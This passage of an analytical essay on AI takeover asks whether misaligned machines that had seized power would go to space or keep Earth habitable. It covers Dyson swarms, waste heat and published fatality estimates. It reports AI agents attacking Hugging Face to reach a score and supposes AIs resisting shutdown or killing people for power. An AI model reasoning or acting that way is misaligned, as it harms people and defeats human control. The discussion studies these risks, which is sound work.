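More capable models could also behave differently even if their goals stayed the same. Like Omohundro's chess robot, a model that accepts shutdown today might resist once it had a good enough chance of succeeding. But if much of today's resistance comes from misunderstanding what people want, more capable models might resist less because they understand their instructions better.

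## Whether space or Earth suits machines better

Whether machines would compete with living things depends on both what they want and where their equipment works best. Schmidhuber and Bardi expect resources, above all sunlight, to draw machines into space. Space has far more sunlight, but a computer also has to lose heat, withstand radiation, get spare parts and exchange signals, and at present nearly all of these are easier on Earth.

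### Sunlight

The Sun gives off about 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts. At Earth's distance *d*, this light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd², while Earth, with radius *r*, blocks only a disc with an area of πr². The share that Earth intercepts is therefore

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d²

Earth has a radius of 6,371 km and orbits at an average of 149.6 million km from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. For a single solar panel, the difference between space and Earth is much smaller. A square metre facing the Sun above the atmosphere receives 1,361 watts, and a satellite in a "dawn-dusk" orbit, which follows the line between day and night, is almost always in sunlight. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), by Google researchers Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, states that a panel in such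 an orbit can receive up to eight times as much energy in a year as one on the ground at mid-latitudes. The best desert sites average roughly 300 watts per square metre, so the advantage over them is closer to four or five times than to the seven that Bardi gives.

In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computers in the largest AI data centre needed 946 megawatts of power. Solar panels in orbit that turned 22 percent of sunlight into electricity would have to cover about 3.2 square kilometres to supply this. The same panels on the ground at mid-latitudes would have to cover about 25 square kilometres, and the data centre would also need batteries for the night.

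Even so, machines on Earth could grow for a long time before running short of sunlight. Panels covering 1 percent of the Sahara would produce about 6 trillion watts, well above the world's present average electricity use.

### Heat

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. On Earth, air or water flowing past the chips carries the heat away. Space is cold, but its vacuum insulates a satellite much as the vacuum in a thermos flask insulates hot coffee, so the satellite can cool itself only by giving off infrared radiation.

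A flat radiator with area *A* and both faces exposed gives off

P = 2εσAT⁴

where *T* is its temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), σ is a constant equal to 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and ε is the emissivity, which measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator. At 300 K (27 °C) and an emissivity of 0.9, each square metre gets rid of about 827 watts. The largest data centre's 946 megawatts would therefore need about 1.1 square kilometres of radiator. Saxena (2026), in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*, gives an industry figure of 13,000 square feet per megawatt, which comes to almost exactly the same area.

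A real radiator at this temperature would have to be larger, because it also absorbs some sunlight and some infrared radiation from Earth. Engineers can limit the sunlight by turning the radiator edge-on to the Sun. They can also reduce the area needed by running it hotter, since the heat it gives off rises with the fourth power of its temperature. At 77 °C, 0.6 square kilometres would be enough, though the chips would have to run hotter than the radiator.

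Heat doesn't rule out large computers in space, since even the larger radiator would have only about a third of the area of the solar panels. A thin dark panel facing the Sun near Earth settles at about 58 °C, because it radiates from both faces all the energy it absorbs. If chips on its back used the electricity it generated, the total heat would stay the same. The difficulty is spreading each chip's heat from a space a few centimetres across over a wide surface. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes shortening the heat's path by building the solar cells, chips and radiator into one panel.

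A data centre on Earth that shed 946 megawatts of heat entirely by evaporating water would need nearly 400 litres every second. That is a lot for a dry region but a small part of a large river's flow, and a site by the sea could use seawater.

Air and water can cool machines well only while the machines release much less heat than Earth absorbs from the Sun, because the planet itself can lose heat only by radiating it into space. If machines burning fuel or running fusion reactors released as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, the planet's average temperature would rise by more than 50 °C.

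### Radiation and repairs

The atmosphere and Earth's magnetic field protect computers on the ground from most fast particles from the Sun and deep space. In orbit, these particles gradually damage chips. A single particle can also flip a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1.

To find out how much radiation would matter, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put one of Google's AI chips, a TPU, in a proton beam. They expected a shielded chip in low orbit to absorb about 150 rads (a unit of radiation dose) a year, or 750 over a five-year mission. The chip's memory began to malfunction at 2,000 rads, but the radiation caused no permanent failure even at 15,000.

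Flipped bits were a bigger problem. The chip made an undetected error about once every 17 rads, which would mean about nine a year in orbit. If it answered one question a second, radiation would spoil roughly one answer in 3 million, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider probably acceptable. But training a large model can take thousands of chips working together for months. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would make an undetected error about every six minutes. The researchers say the effect on training needs more study.

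Chips became less sensitive to radiation over several generations, but the Google team notes that this trend has not continued in the most advanced ones. Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* raises similar doubts about sending Nvidia's latest designs into space. Machines on the Moon or in the asteroid belt would also lack the protection Earth's magnetic field gives to low orbits.

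When a TPU fails on Earth, a technician replaces it. Nobody can do this cheaply in orbit, so the simplest solution is to launch spares. Suppose 5 percent of chips failed each year. Only 77 percent would still work after five years, so the owner would have to launch about 30 percent more than it needed. Capable repair robots would remove most of this disadvantage, so it is a stronger reason to stay on the ground for today's companies than for the far more advanced machines in most arguments about AI and living things.

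### Launch costs, materials and signal delay

Launching a kilogram into low orbit costs about $3,600, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. They think the price could fall to $200 by the mid-2030s. SpaceX's prices have fallen by about 20 percent each time the total mass it has launched doubled. Starting from $1,800 per kilogram, the price of the company's Falcon Heavy rocket when it was introduced, a fall to $200 takes nearly ten more doublings:

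1,800 × 0.8ⁿ = 200, so n ≈ 9.8

SpaceX had launched about 400 tonnes by then. Doubling that total ten times would require launching roughly 370,000 tonnes more, or about 180 flights a year for ten years by Starship, the company's largest rocket.

At $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite like SpaceX's current Starlink models would cost about $810 per kilowatt for each year of the satellite's life. American data centres pay between $570 and $3,000 for the same amount of electricity. Launch costs might therefore stop being prohibitive, but the comparison doesn't show that orbit would be cheaper overall. It leaves out the cost of building the satellite, and the Google team doesn't present it as a full economic analysis.

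The energy needed to reach orbit is a much smaller obstacle. It takes at least 33 million joules per kilogram, and a Starlink-type satellite in constant sunlight would generate enough for its own mass in about eight days. Rockets waste a lot of energy, so the real figure is several times higher, but the satellite would still generate that much well within its five-year life. Leaving Earth might therefore be much easier for a machine industry that could build rockets cheaply than it is for people.

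An artificial agent could build from materials already in space. Escaping Earth's gravity takes about 22 times as much energy per kilogram as escaping the Moon's. Lunar rock contains plenty of silicon, aluminium, iron and oxygen, and some asteroids contain the carbon and water that most of the Moon lacks. But turning rock into computer chips takes extremely pure chemicals, hundreds of manufacturing steps and machines that only a few companies can make, and all of that industry is on Earth.

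Distance also delays signals. Light takes about 2 thousandths of a second to reach a satellite 650 km overhead, 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, and between 15 and 31 minutes to reach Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt. A half-hour delay matters little for a month-long calculation, but it makes it impossible to drive a car or perform surgery on Earth from the asteroid belt. An agent spread between Earth and Ceres would have trouble acting as a single agent, because an ordinary processor runs more than a trillion steps in the time a signal takes to travel between them.

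### What Earth offers

For any machine that exists today, Earth's main advantage is its industry: mines, refineries, chip factories, power grids, and people who know how to run them. But solar panels on Earth produce no power at night, which is about half the time, and clouds and dust reduce their output for much of the rest. Damp air and salt corrode metal, and floods and earthquakes can wreck a site. Low orbit has hazards too, because oxygen atoms there wear away exposed surfaces, and fragments of old satellites can hit new ones.

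Other drawbacks of Earth come from people. Saxena reports that voters in ten American states backed restrictions on data centres in November 2026, and that two new reactors at a Georgia power station took 15 years to complete. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* describes orbit as a way to avoid land permits, environmental studies and local opposition.

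These are good reasons for a company to consider orbit, but like the taxes and laws in Moravec's story, they would stop mattering once machines no longer obeyed people. Companies' current interest in space is therefore weak evidence about where independent machines would choose to go.

### Orbital data centres by late 2026

In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, the research effort that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe. Their example is a cluster of 81 satellites within a kilometre of a central one, about 650 km above Earth. The satellites fly only 100 to 200 metres from their neighbours because chips working on the same AI model have to exchange huge amounts of data. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so doubling the distance cuts the light a receiver collects to a quarter. Most satellite links carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second over thousands of kilometres, but the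 design needs about 10,000. A laboratory test over a short distance reached 800 gigabits per second in each direction.

Google launched its first test satellite in October 2026. According to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*, it is about the size of a refrigerator and carries four TPUs, which can run for about 15 minutes before they must stop to cool. Google has also booked a launch on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket for more satellites (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*).

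The American company Starcloud had already put an Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip, into orbit in November 2025. Patria.cz's *Malý krok pro člověka, velký skok pro AI?*, a Czech report, says the satellite ran one of Google's small language models and trained another on Shakespeare's works. The table's details of this and later Starcloud satellites come from *Nvidia вложилась в Starcloud* (2026), a Russian news report, and those of SpaceX's planned Starmind satellites come from Engadget.

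| Satellite | Size | Power | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-1 | 60 kg | About 0.08 kW | Launched in November 2025 |
| Google's test satellite | Four TPUs | About one server's worth of computing | Launched in October 2026 |
| Starcloud-2 | 450 kg | About 8 kW | Planned for January 2027 |
| Starcloud-3 | 3 tonnes | About 200 kW | In development |
| Starmind | About 72 Nvidia chips | 175 kW on average | Up to a million planned |

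On 25 November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites' use of radio in the United States, approved SpaceX's application for Starmind. The American Astronomical Society, the satellite company Viasat and Amazon's satellite business had all opposed it, partly because of the risk of collisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026).

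TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* reports that the approval mainly covers backup radio links and doesn't settle how SpaceX will deal with debris above 600 km. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033 and all of them by November 2040. About 17,000 satellites are in orbit now.

A million Starmind satellites would supply 175 gigawatts of computing, about a twentieth of the world's average electricity use. If each lasted five years, as Starcloud expects its own satellites to, SpaceX would have to replace about 550 a day. CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* reports that the company's application called the project a first step towards a civilisation that can use the entire output of its star. Satellites that collected all of that output would form a Dyson swarm, and people are proposing the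 first step towards one for commercial reasons.

Cooling looks feasible in theory. By the radiator formula, the 1,700 square feet (about 158 square metres) that Engadget gives for each Starmind satellite could shed 175 kilowatts at about 50 °C. New Atlas gives only 110 square metres. A radiator that size would have to run at about 80 °C to shed the same heat, which would leave the chips less margin.

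Nothing in orbit yet approaches the scale of a data centre. Matching the largest one on Earth would take about 4,700 Starcloud-3 satellites, weighing 14,000 tonnes in total. Launching them would cost roughly $51 billion at today's price, or $3 billion if the price fell to $200 per kilogram. Rockets are also in short supply. Saxena reports that one rocket model failed in November 2026, destroying 40 Amazon satellites, and that launches of another from Florida had stopped for at least six weeks.

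In the meantime, small computers in orbit may be useful for processing the data that satellites collect. Satellites take more pictures than they can send down, so a computer on board can pick out a failing crop or a fire and send only that. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) treats this work as an early stage and regards it as an open question how satellites could compete with data centres on the ground.

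### Why cold helps computation

Over much longer periods, temperature might matter more to machines than launch costs. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer can't erase information for free. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves only one. The disorder that disappears from the memory, which physicists measure as entropy, has to go somewhere else. If it goes into the surroundings as heat, the computer must give off at least

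E = kT ln 2

for each bit, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. At 300 K, the limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In deep space, where the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 K, it is about 110 times lower. A refrigerator can't provide the same saving, because running it takes at least as much energy as the colder computer saves.

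Today's computers gain almost nothing from this. Nvidia's H100 uses about 700 watts to do roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is more than 200 million times Landauer's limit for one bit. Each operation handles many bits, so the true gap is smaller, but still very large.

Machines working near Landauer's limit would get more computing from each joule in colder surroundings, but colder places are usually farther from a star. The table compares computers at different distances from the Sun, assuming that each works exactly at the limit and has the temperature of a small dark sphere in sunlight. All figures except temperature are relative to the values at Earth's distance.

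| At the distance of | Temperature | Sunlight per square metre | Erasures per joule | Erasures per square metre of collector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 447 K | 6.7 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| Earth | 278 K | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 122 K | 1/27 | 2.3 | 1/12 |
| Neptune | 51 K | 1/900 | 5.5 | 1/165 |

A solar-powered computer would do better near the Sun, as long as its parts could stand the heat. A machine that carried its own fuel could make it last longer somewhere cold.

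Such a machine would also have to compute slowly. The heat from erasing a bit is proportional to the temperature, but the heat a radiator gives off is proportional to the fourth power of the temperature. A computer ten times colder can therefore erase ten times as many bits with each joule, but only a thousandth as many per second for each square metre of radiator.

### The outer Galaxy

Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, apply this reasoning to the whole Milky Way. They suggest that astronomers have found no sign of advanced alien civilisations because those civilisations have moved to the Galaxy's cold outer regions, where astronomers rarely search.

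Starlight warms any solid object in space, and there is less of it farther from the Galaxy's centre. Far enough out, the Galaxy is effectively a single point of light, so the intensity of its light falls as 1/*R*², where *R* is the distance from the centre. Since an object's radiation depends on the fourth power of its temperature, the temperature falls as 1/√*R*, and the computing available from each joule rises as √*R*. Doubling the distance therefore gives about 41 percent more computing per joule. The outer regions also have fewer exploding stars to damage equipment.

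The supply of material limits how far out a civilisation would move. The density of stars in the Galaxy's disc falls by about 63 percent for every 10,000 light years outwards, so a civilisation that went too far would have little to build with. Ćirković and Bradbury expect it to stop where the gain in efficiency no longer makes up for the loss of material. They picture compact civilisations that stay in one place, like city-states, instead of empires that spread from star to star.

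The motive is more doubtful than the physics here. Ćirković and Bradbury assume that advanced civilisations try to process information as efficiently as possible, and they call this their most controversial assumption. An agent that wanted the digits of pi soon would care more about how much energy it could use each second than about how many digits it got from each joule. Even an agent that valued efficiency would need over 2 million years to reach the edge of the Galaxy's disc at 1 percent of the speed of light, because the edge is more than 20,000 light years from the Sun.

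### Waiting for the universe to cool

A civilisation might get more computation from its energy by waiting than by moving, because the expansion of the universe cools the radiation that fills it. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) calculate that the temperature will level off at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K in roughly 1.4 trillion years. By Landauer's formula, a joule saved until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as a joule used now. The three suggest that advanced civilisations may already exist but be dormant until the universe is colder, and call this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through hot summers.

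Reversible computing, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, can avoid most erasures. But Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilisation would still have to erase bits to correct errors, so Landauer's limit would still apply to it. They also note that below about 10⁻⁸ K, quantum effects would cause more errors than heat does. A civilisation that started work when the universe had cooled to that temperature would wait only 270 billion years, and could erase about 300 million times as many bits with the same energy as it could today.

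Either gain is huge, but a civilisation could get it only if it protected its stores from rivals, stopped its own members from using them early, and cared about the distant future almost as much as the present.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that the calculation depends on a hidden assumption that the entropy from erased bits must go into the radiation that fills the universe. It could go into other matter instead. Suppose a civilisation has a hot rock and a cold one. An engine running between them can power the erasures and push the entropy into the cold rock until both rocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased this way does not depend on how cold the sky is. The present universe is full of such temperature differences, including stars surrounded by cold space.

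By this argument, using these differences now doesn't reduce what the civilisation can do later, as long as it doesn't let the entropy escape into radiation it doesn't control. It would have a reason to wait only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every difference in that matter. Bennett and colleagues caution that both arguments rely on a simplified picture of the expanding universe and might fail under a realistic one.

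The reply seems convincing about the physics of erasure, and it removes a possible reason for machines to stay quiet for a trillion years. Machines would not leave nearby matter alone in the meantime under either account. Sandberg and colleagues expect a civilisation to expand and secure raw materials before it goes dormant. Bennett and colleagues argue that the cooling of the universe gives it an extra reason to take control of as much matter as possible, even matter with no useful energy left.

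### Earth first, then both

Machines would start on Earth, and the nearest resources are usually the cheapest. Mining companies have known for decades that some asteroids contain platinum, but they still dig for it in South Africa. Greater intelligence would make asteroids easier to reach, but it would also make it easier to mine the seabed or cover a plain with solar panels, so the choice depends on relative cost. If an orbital panel produces eight times as much energy as one on the ground over the same lifetime, it is the better choice when it costs less than eight times as much. Compared with a panel in the best deserts, it would have to cost less than four or five times as much.

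People who expect machines to leave can fairly reply that machines could go to space without using up Earth first. A machine industry could send a small factory to the Moon while the rest kept growing here. How soon depends on the mass of the smallest set of equipment that can make all its own parts, including chips. If 1,000 tonnes were enough, five Starship flights could carry it. If the equipment then doubled its mass every year, it would reach about a billion tonnes in 20 years. If the set weighed a million tonnes, the machines would need 5,000 flights and a much larger industry on Earth to support them.

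Nobody knows which figure is closer. Yamakawa roughly estimates that machines could take more than a century to become fully self-sufficient, which suggests they would stay on Earth and compete with living things for a long time. Much more capable machines might become self-sufficient sooner.

Once machines could build in space and on Earth, they would have reasons to use both, just as a company with mines in Chile and Ireland has reasons to run both. Whether they would give up Earth's resources for the sake of living things depends on how much they would lose and how much they cared about those living things.

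Some machines might stay on Earth even if space were physically better in every way, because what they wanted was here. An agent that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi could do that anywhere, so it could leave as soon as the move was worth the resources. An agent that wanted to run a hospital, protect a coral reef or win an election would need to stay. That is reassuring only if its goal is good for the others who live here. A cleaning robot that wanted spotless floors would also have no reason to leave, and it might come to see animals that track in mud as a problem.

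## What it would cost machines to leave Earth habitable, and whether they would pay

Suppose misaligned machines have already won a struggle for power. They run the factories and power stations, people can't switch them off, and they can build in space as well as on Earth. Living things would then have to survive on whatever the machines chose to leave them. Most people who have written about this situation think the machines would give up very little by leaving Earth habitable, but they disagree about whether machines with other goals would give up even that much.

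### Yudkowsky's gap in the swarm

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky responds to people who expect machines to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, so a Dyson swarm with a gap for Earth would give up that share of its energy. The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but his wealth gives him no reason to. Likewise, an agent with no interest in anything on Earth wouldn't leave the gap, because it would get slightly less of what it did want. People couldn't count on trading their work for the sunlight either, since comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that their work would be worth as much to the machines as the sunlight.

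Several readers disliked the Arnault example. One estimated that Arnault has given away roughly $100 million, so anyone who guessed that such a rich man would spare something for others would have been right. Another pointed out that people would be asking to keep something they already had, which is easier to grant than a request for a gift. Yudkowsky answers that the comparison has a narrow purpose. If Arnault spent $77 on a cookie, his wanting to would explain the purchase far better than his $170 billion. This seems right as a reply to the argument from size, but it leaves open whether machines would want to spare Earth, which Yudkowsky treats as a separate question.

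One reader asked instead whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if other billionaires would find out. An AI that expected to meet other powerful AIs, perhaps alien ones, might spare its creators because doing so would take few resources and show that it could be trusted. Others doubted this, because the other AIs might not distrust an AI for exploiting someone too weak to retaliate.

Leaving a gap for sunlight might not be enough to keep Earth habitable. The collectors would eventually give off the energy they caught as infrared radiation. If they were closer to the Sun than Earth is, and radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much power from them as it now gets from sunlight. That might keep the planet warm without a gap, but its plants would die because they can't photosynthesize with infrared. With a gap, Earth would receive sunlight as well as the infrared,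 and overheat. The machines would therefore also have to point their radiators away from Earth, which would take slightly more resources.

### Heat from a growing industry

In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano worries that machines would ruin Earth's climate as a by-product of building industry very quickly. He considers this a more plausible danger than a Dyson swarm.

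Waste heat shows how this could happen. Nachtrieb and Smith point out that better efficiency can't solve the problem, because all the energy we use eventually becomes heat. People now use about 20 trillion watts, and Earth absorbs about 122,000 trillion watts of sunlight. One percent of that sunlight is 1,220 trillion watts, or 61 times present human energy use. Six doublings of our energy use would exceed it, since 2⁶ = 64.

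The fourth-power rule for radiators applies to the whole planet too. If *h* is the extra heat as a share of absorbed sunlight, and the average surface temperature is now 288 K (15 °C), the new temperature is roughly

T = 288 × (1 + h)^(1/4)

| Extra heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from 20 trillion watts | Warming by this formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9 | 0.7 °C |
| 10% | 9.3 | 7 °C |
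| 100% | 12.6 | 54 °C |

The formula probably understates the warming, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. The extra heat in the top row is about 60 percent of the warming effect of doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. Climate scientists expect such a doubling to warm the planet by about 3 °C, so the actual warming for the top row may be nearly 2 °C.

At familiar growth rates, all this would take centuries. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) notes that human energy supply had doubled in 30 years. If it kept doubling that fast, in about 400 years it would match all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that even if energy use grew by about 1 percent a year, it would make a planet like Earth uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years.

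Machines that built more machines could get there much sooner. If their industry started at today's level of energy use and doubled every year, it would produce the heat in the top row after six years and the heat in the bottom row within thirteen. Less than a year later, by the same formula, the surface would reach 100 °C, which Nachtrieb and Smith call the Kelvin Limit. Most animals and plants would have died long before that.

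This could happen even if the machines wanted no one dead. If they cared only about output, they would have no reason to limit the heat until it threatened their own equipment, and some electronics can work at temperatures that would kill a person. The change would also be too fast for most species to adapt or move.

The calculation applies to energy that adds heat to the planet, such as nuclear fusion or power beamed down from orbit. Solar panels on the ground add much less, because they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. Machines could also avoid the heat by moving their industry into space early, but that might slow them down.

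### Delay, guards and the planet's own material

Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay the machines by more like a month than a year. Altogether, he thinks killing people could increase an AI's resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion.

A rough calculation shows how a month could cost so little. Because the universe is expanding, even a probe that travelled at almost the speed of light could never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16 billion light years away. This limit shrinks by about one light year every year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so the share of reachable space that a civilisation loses by waiting a year is about

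3 × 1 / (16 × 10⁹) ≈ 1 in 5 billion

An agent that delayed by a month would lose about 1 part in 60 billion of the resources it could otherwise use. The loss would be similar for an agent that never left the solar system, because the Sun will keep shining for about 5 billion years, or 60 billion months.

For an agent that could settle the Milky Way, the delay would matter far more than the lost sunlight. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so the light that falls on Earth is a tiny fraction of what the agent could collect.

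Soares expects machines to find killing people easier than watching them in case they build a rival, but Christiano thinks watching them would take few resources. He says that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. A reply in the same discussion suggests assigning each person several AI police, which could also look after people. If each person had two, and each used a kilowatt, the police for 8 billion people would use 16 trillion watts. That is nearly as much power as humanity uses now, but only about 4 parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's output.

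These figures apply to machines that are already secure. An AI that had only just taken over might be short of energy and robots, and guarding billions of people who wanted to stop it could take a lot of both. Killing them would also use up resources, because they would fight back.

These estimates also leave out Earth's own rock and metal. An agent with access to billions of planets wouldn't need them, but for one confined to the solar system and short of material, giving them up might be the largest sacrifice in leaving Earth habitable.

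### Christiano's case for slight concern

Christiano argues that if killing people would get an AI only a billionth more of what it wants, any preference about people that outweighed this gain would decide whether they survived. He thinks Soares should therefore have asked whether an AI would have such a preference, instead of listing small advantages of killing them.

Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year. People would spend more than that on things like the environment, the treatment of fictional characters, and gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, so it could easily end up caring slightly about the civilisation that built it and had dealt with it for years. He thinks someone could reasonably put the chance of this as low as 50 percent, but not 10 percent.

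Yudkowsky thinks people are kind because of a particular set of accidents. For instance, our ancestors had to trade favours, and they understood others by imagining themselves in their place. In a separate exchange, Christiano replied that if so many different things can each make a creature a little kinder, kindness is less likely to be rare. AI systems also learn by imitating people, and developers reward them for acting kindly.

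The agents that attacked Hugging Face provide some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Their doubts about the attack rarely stopped them, so a system can have something like concern for others and still override it. But those agents thought they might miss the passing score they wanted if they held back. Christiano is talking about a case where an AI would give up almost nothing by holding back, and nobody has been able to test an AI system in such a case.

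A small preference could also lead an AI to harm people. An AI that picked up a trace of kindness from human writing might also pick up a trace of spite, or of enjoyment of power over others. Christiano accepts that an AI might care about people in ways that conflict with their survival. He considers spite unlikely, because it would rarely help a system score well in training.

### Whether the concern would be for people as they are

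Soares replied that an AI is moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he expects it to build an improved copy of them, which he doesn't count as sparing anyone. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature. With enough power, they might also want to stop wild animals from suffering and change landscapes to suit their taste. The result might be beautiful, but it wouldn't be the nature they had set out to preserve.

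*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, develops this reply. It argues that an AI's preferences would affect one another, so one that wanted to preserve people would probably also want to change them, just as a conservationist might want to remove mosquitoes that kill children. The AI might also misunderstand what people want. If it cared about "free people getting what they want" and granted every wish that didn't use too much energy, it would end humanity as soon as one person wished for that. Or it might count all animals as people, almost equally, and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth.

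These examples make a strong case that a little concern would not give people a good future, but a weaker one that it would not let them survive. An AI would have to understand a great deal about people to grant their wishes well, but much less to leave them and their planet alone. Christiano argues that people trying to help an animal usually try something else when they see that it hates what they are doing. An AI could ask people whether they wanted it to replace them.

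A reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests a kind of concern that might avoid Soares's objection. An AI that learned from human culture might respect the boundaries of creatures that already exist without wanting to create more of them or improve them, so it would have no use for improved copies. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly doubt that this norm would survive as the AI became more capable and revised its own goals.

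Even an AI that wanted these particular people to live might not leave them Earth. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. He thinks boiling the oceans and keeping people in a shelter would use fewer resources. Scanning their brains and running them as computer simulations would use fewer still, perhaps a trillionth or less. An AI that cared very little about people might choose one of these options. Greenblatt counts scanning people as killing them unless they would accept it on reflection.

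### When a small cost becomes a large one

A month's delay is a small loss only for an agent that cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. An agent that valued everything 5 percent less for each year it had to wait would lose about 0.4 percent of everything it hoped for if it were delayed a month. That is more than 200 million times the 1 part in 60 billion that a patient agent would lose, so slight concern would no longer be enough to make it wait. Greenblatt adds that such an agent would be less likely to take over, because it would care less about later rewards and be more willing to accept a deal.

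An AI might also care slightly but never act on it. Greenblatt says people and organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny priorities unrelated to their other work. Someone might prefer that a certain beetle not die out, and think it worth a dollar, but never find out where to send the dollar. Greenblatt thinks AIs rebuilding the whole planet might be better placed to act on such small preferences.

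Competition between AI systems could change the calculation more than anything else. A month's delay hardly reduces the total resources available, but it could greatly reduce the share of an AI that waits while others don't. Suppose two equal AIs each double their industry every month and will eventually divide space in proportion to their size. If one stops for a month to protect Earth's climate, the other becomes twice as large, and the first one's share falls from a half to a third. Even if their industries doubled only once a year, its share would fall to about 49 percent. In a war, an AI that fell a few days behind might lose everything. An AI willing to give up only a millionth of its resources to save humanity would not accept losses this large.

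The two AIs could avoid the problem by agreeing to limit how much heat they each released on Earth, since both would then keep their half. Each would have to monitor the other and trust it not to break the agreement. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. He thinks people are less likely to be killed for their resources by an indifferent AI than to be killed by a weak AI trying to win power or by an AI whose preferences are incompatible with human survival. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI would probably gain a decisive advantage quickly.

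By Hendrycks's argument, competition could also, over many generations of AI systems, remove any concern they have for people. However, selection against a very small concern would be weak. If kinder AIs left a millionth fewer copies in each generation, after 1,000 generations they would still have 99.9 percent of the copies they would otherwise have had. The concern would disappear much faster if acting on it meant losing a race.

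### Estimates of how many people would die

In the same 2025 notes, Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die on average, with about a 25 percent chance of human extinction. These numbers are his judgements about a situation that nobody has observed, and he describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

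| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industry makes Earth uninhabitable or otherwise kills people | 15% | With extinction included, about 30% of people die on average |
| AIs kill people to gain or keep power | 5%, if industry has not caused extinction | In those cases, about 25% of people die on average |
| AIs actively want people dead or drastically altered | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

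Greenblatt estimates about a 25 percent chance that industry would kill a large share of humanity. He starts with an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a small reason to keep people alive, because they might care about people or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, might reward them for it. He then allows about a 20 percent chance that a small reason wouldn't be enough, because of impatience, competition or neglect. This leaves about a 70 percent chance that a small reason exists and is enough, and about a 30 percent chance that it is missing or too weak. He lowers the 30 percent to 25 because some AIs might care much more than slightly or might not want to expand fast.

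The result depends heavily on the 85 percent figure. One reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put it at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The main reason was that developers would have to get a lot right for an AI to have lasting care for people, and if they managed that, there probably wouldn't be a takeover. With that estimate and Greenblatt's other assumptions, the chance of industry killing most people would be roughly 90 percent.

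In 2026, John-Clark Levin objected to the idea that about half of humanity might die. He expects either relatively few deaths or almost total extinction. His estimates cover all possible outcomes of superintelligence, including those in which AI never takes over.

| Outcome | Levin's estimate |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo | 29% |
| Between 1% and 99% of people die | 8% |
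| Fewer than 1% of people die | 63% |

One of Levin's reasons is that people would fight rather than let the oceans boil, and would either defeat the AI before it became too strong or give it a reason to exterminate them. Another is that societies hold up well until their defences fail. Hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic, for example, but once patients overwhelm them, the death rate can rise more than tenfold. He also compares takeovers to plane crashes. Most accidents kill nobody, but about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of impacts would kill some passengers and spare the rest.

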